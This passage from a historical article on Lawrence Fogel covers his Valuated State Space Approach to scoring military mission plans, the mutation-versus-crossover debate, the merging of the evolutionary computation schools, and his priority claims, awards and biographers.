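### Putting a number on a mission

A program like this needs a way to score plans, and Fogel found that his military clients often could not say exactly what they wanted. He thought this was a problem for any method, saying, "if the problem isn't well defined, I'm not going to solve it". Evolution is especially vulnerable because it selects plans only by their score, so a badly chosen score will produce plans that score well but perform badly in the field.

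Fogel's solution was the Valuated State Space Approach. He told the San Diego Reader that he had invented it about ten years earlier, on the six-hour drive home from a discouraging meeting at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. He had asked F-16 pilots there what their best fallback would be if a mission failed, and they said they talked about winning, not losing. Fogel thought people usually describe only their "golden future". He wanted them to describe silver and copper futures too, all the way down to catastrophe, because avoiding bad outcomes matters to people as much as reaching good ones.

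For example, a planner might have to choose between two cruise missile strikes on a target near a mosque. The planner lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, gives each a value, and estimates how likely each is under each plan. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Chance under plan A | Chance under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first strike destroys the target | 100 | 80% | 60% |
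| A second strike destroys the target | 60 | 5% | 15% |
| The target survives and nothing else is hit | 20 | 5% | 24% |
| A missile hits the mosque | −200 | 10% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **64.0** | **71.8** |

Each score is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its chance. For plan A, that is 80 + 3 + 1 − 20 = 64. Plan B scores higher because it is much less likely to end in catastrophe. A planner who thought only about the golden future would choose plan A, which is more likely to succeed at the first attempt.

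The result depends heavily on the values people assign. If hitting the mosque counts as −100 instead of −200, plan A scores 74.0 and plan B 72.8, so the ranking reverses. People have to state their priorities to use the approach, but it gives them no way to check whether those priorities are right.

Decision theorists had been scoring outcomes like this for decades, multiplying values by probabilities, and AML had already turned a pilot's goals into a score. Fogel's contribution was to use a full list of outcomes, including the bad ones, as the payoff for an evolutionary program. In *Intelligently interactive combat simulation* (2001), Fogel, Porto and Alexander say that the approach can represent any mission, and describe using it with evolutionary programming for cruise missile planning and simulated tank warfare.

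Real missile planning involves many more considerations than the example. Fogel said that people took 12 or 13 hours to plan a mission by hand. They had to choose which ship should fire which missile at which target, and when, and avoid firing over another ship in case a missile misfired. They also preferred to use up the missiles on a ship about to go home before those on one that had just arrived.

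Some officers objected that a computer program could not replace 20 years of experience in tactics. Fogel considered this a fair point and answered that officers could add their own ideas to the initial population of plans. Good ideas would survive selection and bad ones would quickly disappear, while the program might also suggest things that nobody had thought of. This answer is reasonable as long as the score includes what the officers know from experience to be important. If the score leaves something important out, selection will discard their good ideas along with the bad.

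Fogel also offered the approach to a two-star admiral who had just started a new post at the Pentagon. By Fogel's account, the admiral refused because he did not want anyone to be able to measure how well he was doing his job. Fogel offered to let him use it in secret, but the admiral still refused. Fogel thought he was shirking his responsibility to understand his mission.

When he spoke to the San Diego Reader, Fogel was also bidding for work screening shipping containers entering the United States. Inspectors opened only 1 or 2 percent of them, chosen at random. He proposed searching the shipping data for inconsistencies, such as a container that weighed more than its declared weight. The company later helped develop PREDICT, a system the US Food and Drug Administration uses to choose which imported products to examine. The agency gave the development team an award in 2010, three years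 after Fogel's death.

Natural Selection, Inc. still operates in San Diego as a consultancy in machine learning and related methods. In 2016 David was its president and Gary its chief executive, and the company did predictive analytics and forecasting for clients in medicine, industry and defence.

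## How was his work received, and was he first?

In the 1960s Fogel's standing was highest among cyberneticists. According to Umpleby's *ASC History*, the American Society for Cybernetics grew in August 1964 out of a discussion group that had met monthly in Washington since the late 1950s. Fogel became the society's president in 1969. He was also founding editor-in-chief of its *Journal of Cybernetics*, a forerunner of today's *Cybernetics and Systems*. With L. Finegold, he translated *Modeling of Thinking and the Mind* (1967) by the Soviet surgeon N. M. Amosov.

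Fogel was the society's second elected president, though sources disagree on whether he was its second president or its third overall. Piuri calls him the second, and prints a photograph of Warren McCulloch handing him the gavel in Toronto on 14 May 1969. An encyclopaedia entry, *American Society for Cybernetics*, puts Paul Henshaw before McCulloch, which makes Fogel third. Henshaw presided when the society was set up, but only as temporary chairman, and Umpleby names McCulloch as the first elected president.

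McCulloch was famous for modelling nerve cells, the route to machine intelligence that Fogel had rejected, so the society evidently accepted both approaches. But American cybernetics soon declined. According to Umpleby, nobody held a conference on the subject in the United States between 1974 and 1980.

### What readers made of the 1966 book

Lindgren and Warren Brodey wrote favourably about the work in *Human Enhancement*, a 1968 magazine article. It gives a section to Fogel, Owens and Walsh and concludes that their method "appears to offer an extremely powerful tool", though they had tried it only on fairly simple problems. Lindgren and Brodey thought evolutionary programming would have to run at several levels of abstraction at once before a machine could model anything as complicated as a person.

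They also compared it with a flight controller from the company Adaptronics. Engineers normally try to keep random noise out of a control system, but this controller generated noise on purpose, tried out the resulting signals and kept the ones that steadied the aircraft. So Fogel was not the only engineer of the time using randomness. However, the article is weak evidence that Fogel's method worked well, because it mostly paraphrases him and tests nothing.

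Artificial intelligence researchers were focused on other approaches. Solomonoff (1966) surveyed research since 1960 in *Some recent work in artificial intelligence*. Like Fogel, he was interested in machines that improve their own performance, but his long discussion was about the hand-written rules of heuristic programming.

Researchers also had a discouraging precedent. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg had published an attempt to make a computer evolve a very simple program. Bremermann (1962) reports in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that the computer took 1,000 times longer than it would have by pure chance, and that several colleagues had run into trouble with evolution on complicated problems.

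### Is mutation enough?

The main technical objection to evolutionary programming was that mutation is too weak a search method without recombination of two parents. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, had explained this problem four years before Fogel's book.

He began by showing that speed alone could not rescue a bad search. By his estimate, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most about 10^93 bits. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A search therefore has to be selective, and a search that changes one thing at a time can get stuck. In Bremermann's smallest example, a candidate has two genes, each 0 or 1:

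| Genes | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 00 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 |

From 00, either single mutation lowers the payoff, so selection rejects it and the program can't reach 11 one gene at a time. Bremermann called this a point of stagnation. The program can escape by changing both genes at once, but this is rare when there are many genes. With 100 genes and a 1 percent chance of changing each, a particular pair changes with no other changes about once in 27,000 offspring, and a particular three about once in 2.7 million.

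Bremermann guessed that sex evolved to get species out of such traps, and by 1962 he and a programmer, S. Salaff, had tested the idea on a computer. They evolved several solutions to a set of linear equations by mutation until each got stuck, then recombined, or "mated", them in various ways. None of the schemes gave spectacular results. On a second kind of problem, minimising a cost under constraints, mating worked well with four variables or fewer. With eight, the whole population drifted to one side and stagnated again.

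John Holland and his followers, who developed genetic algorithms, had more faith in crossover. They usually write each candidate as a string of 0s and 1s, then combine two parents by cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the ends. If the payoff is the number of 1s, the parents 110000 and 000011 score 2 each, and a cut in the middle gives the offspring 110011, which scores 4. Holland also argued that testing one string gives some information about every pattern it fits. Testing 0000, for example, gives some information about all strings that begin with 0 and all strings that end with 0. He thought crossover could use this information by combining good pieces.

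Defenders of evolutionary programming replied that crossover helps only on certain problems. David Fogel (1998) found support in a forgotten 1967 study, which had concluded that recombination works best when each gene contributes to the payoff independently, as in counting 1s. In Bremermann's trap, the genes' contributions depend on each other. Crossing 01 with 10 produces 11, but both parents score 0, so selection will probably have removed them already.

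The same problem arises with finite-state machines, because a state has no meaning apart from the states it leads to. The two-state machine in the earlier example predicted 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 perfectly, scoring 8 out of 8. Swapping the names of its states throughout gives a second machine that behaves identically and gets the same score. Crossing the two machines, by taking the rules for state A from one and the rules for state B from the other, produces two worse offspring. One always predicts the opposite of what it has just read and scores 5, and the other always predicts 1 and scores 6.

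David Fogel had a family stake in the argument, but Eiben and Schoenauer, who did not, reach a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary Computing*. They report general agreement that whether to use crossover depends on the problem. It is probably worth using if there is a meaningful way to combine two candidates, and otherwise mutation may be enough. This vindicates Lawrence Fogel's choice of mutation for finite-state machines more than it vindicates mutation in general, since Bremermann's arithmetic still applies when several changes have to happen together. Lawrence Fogel had not ruled out recombination in 1966, and the insistence on doing without it came later.

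### Three schools become one field

In the 1960s three groups developed the idea separately. Eiben and Schoenauer describe the original versions roughly as follows.

| School | What evolved | How the program made offspring | Which candidates survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming: Fogel, United States | Finite-state machines | Mutation, one offspring per parent | The better half of parents and offspring together |
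| Genetic algorithms: Holland, United States | Strings of 0s and 1s | Crossover, with some mutation | The offspring, with better parents reproducing more often |
| Evolution strategies: Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, Germany | Lists of numbers | Small random changes to the numbers | The best of the offspring, with or without the parents |

The groups had little reason to read one another. Fogel was an engineer at defence companies who wanted machines that could predict. Holland was studying adaptation at the University of Michigan. Rechenberg and Schwefel were tuning the numbers in engineering designs, and Rechenberg's 1973 book was in German. Each method suited its own problem and did not transfer easily. For example, Rechenberg and Schwefel could vary a design by adding small random numbers to its measurements, but this does not work on the finite-state machines Fogel used.

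David Fogel later gave a more principled explanation in the 1994 paper reprinted in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*. He wrote that genetic algorithms imitate what happens to chromosomes, evolution strategies imitate changes in an individual's behaviour, and evolutionary programming imitates changes in the behaviour of a species. Species do not normally interbreed, so by this reasoning evolutionary programming does not need crossover. The argument is neat, but it came after the 1966 book, which suggested recombination. That suggestion would make little sense if its authors had already thought of their machines as species.

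Eiben and Schoenauer say the schools stayed apart for about 15 years and came together in the early 1990s, though the gap is closer to 25 years if counted from the 1960s. Their shared name, "evolutionary computation", dates from 1991. That same year, David founded the Evolutionary Programming Society, which held its first conference in La Jolla in February 1992.

The evolutionary programming conference at first did more to revive that school, which had had no regular meeting of its own, than to unite it with the others. The schools came together later. In 1996 David became founding editor of a new IEEE journal for the whole field. Its first paper, published in 1997, was a history of the field by Thomas Bäck, Ulrich Hammel and Schwefel, one of the two founders of the German school. The evolutionary programming conference ran until 1998 and then merged with two others to form the Congress on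 Evolutionary Computation, which first met in 1999.

By then evolutionary programming had lost much of what made it distinctive. Eiben and Schoenauer found that its users would evolve any kind of candidate solution, not just finite-state machines. They found that it still differed from evolution strategies in two ways, since it never used crossover and it left some of the choice of survivors to chance. David expected the differences between the schools to be of only historical interest.

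### Was Fogel first?

Fogel was not the first person to simulate evolution on a computer. In *Digital Genesis*, Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) credit Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in John von Neumann's group at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, with doing so first. Barricelli filled a row of cells with symbols and set rules that made each symbol survive or vanish depending on its neighbours. Some symbols formed groups that copied themselves, exchanged material and lived off one another as parasites. Barricelli wanted to reproduce the workings of life, and he began his experiments seven years before Fogel had his idea.

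Alex Fraser, a geneticist, began publishing computer simulations of genetic systems in 1957. He wanted to understand heredity, but his procedure was so close to Holland's that David Fogel lists him among the originators of genetic algorithms. Fraser also attended the 1969 Toronto meeting and appears in the photograph, watching Fogel take the gavel. In experiments reported in 1962, Bremermann tried evolution on mathematical problems he could already solve by other means, so that he could see exactly where it failed.

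Fogel has a better claim to being the first to use evolution to make a machine intelligent, though others had the idea before him. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine by mutating its program and having a human experimenter reward or reject the result. He tried it, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. George Friedman's 1956 master's thesis at UCLA, *Selective feedback computers for engineering synthesis and nervous system analogy*, proposed a machine that would design circuits by random variation and selection. Bull's *Foreword* (2008) cites it among the precursors of the field. Friedberg's 1958 attempt, described in "A learning machine", had the same general aim and actually ran.

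Barricelli's work also complicates the question of who was first. In research published in 1963, he made his digital organisms compete for space by playing a simple game, Tac Tix. The program translated each organism's symbols into a strategy, and the winner reproduced. Fogel's first paper on evolving machines had appeared only the year before.

Fogel can claim credit for treating evolution as a general route to machine intelligence, pursuing it for years and getting it to work on simple problems, where Turing and Friedberg had failed. He may not have borrowed the idea from anyone, since Taylor and colleagues report that it arose independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s.

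His biographers make three narrower claims for him, which hold up unevenly.

Piuri's description of Fogel's dissertation as the "first doctoral dissertation" in the field is probably right, but only because it specifies "doctoral". Friedman had written a master's thesis at the same university eight years earlier.

Fogel, Owens and Walsh have a good claim to have written the first book on evolution as a working method. *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* came out in 1966, before Rechenberg's book (1973) and Holland's (1975). Its only early rival is von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which an editor published the same year, nine years after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann asked how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones, but he never ran his design on a computer or used it to solve problems.

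Decision Science was probably the first company founded with evolutionary programming in mind. ETHW calls it the first company of its kind, and nobody has named an earlier one, but its best-documented product, the simulated fighter pilot, did not evolve anything.

### Awards and biographers

Recognition came late. Fogel was 68 or so when he received his first major award for evolutionary programming, thirty years after the book.

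| Year | Award | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Lifetime Achievement Award, Evolutionary Programming Society | His life's work in evolutionary programming |
| 1998 | Evolutionary Computation Pioneer Award, IEEE Neural Networks Council | Early work in evolutionary computation |
| 2003 | Computational Intelligence Pioneer Award, SPIE (the international society for optical engineering) | Early work in computational intelligence |
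| 2006 | IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award | "extraordinary and pioneering achievements in computational intelligence and evolutionary computation" |

Fogel was the first recipient of the IEEE's Rosenblatt Award, named after the inventor of the perceptron, an early neural network. According to Piuri, he was also the first IEEE Fellow from evolutionary computation. A year after his death, the journal *Evolutionary Intelligence* opened its first issue with a tribute to him, *Dedication* (Bull, 2008).

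The 1996 award came from the society his son had founded, so it is weaker evidence of his reputation than the other three. Much of the writing about him calls for the same caution. Gary Fogel wrote the fullest biography. Piuri, who wrote an obituary, had met Fogel only a few times, but the family supplied the photographs for it. Burgin, whose reminiscence appeared beside the obituary, was by then at Natural Selection, Inc.

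The American Society for Cybernetics' friendly biography of Fogel also contains an uncorrected mistake. It says that he helped organise the society's second and third annual symposia in 1964 and 1965. The society was founded in August 1964, so it is unlikely to have held its second annual symposium that year, and the proceedings of its third came out in 1971. The biography has probably confused the society's meetings with the Cybernetic Sciences Symposium, whose proceedings Fogel co-edited in 1965.

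Even outsiders depend on the Fogel family for the early history of the field. Taylor and colleagues take their figure of ten independent inventions from David Fogel, and Eiben and Schoenauer cite his 1998 collection of early papers for the field's origins in the 1950s. But David publicised his father's predecessors as well as his father. In *Revisiting Overlooked Foundations of Evolutionary Computation* (2010), he was still complaining that most researchers did not know their field's history.
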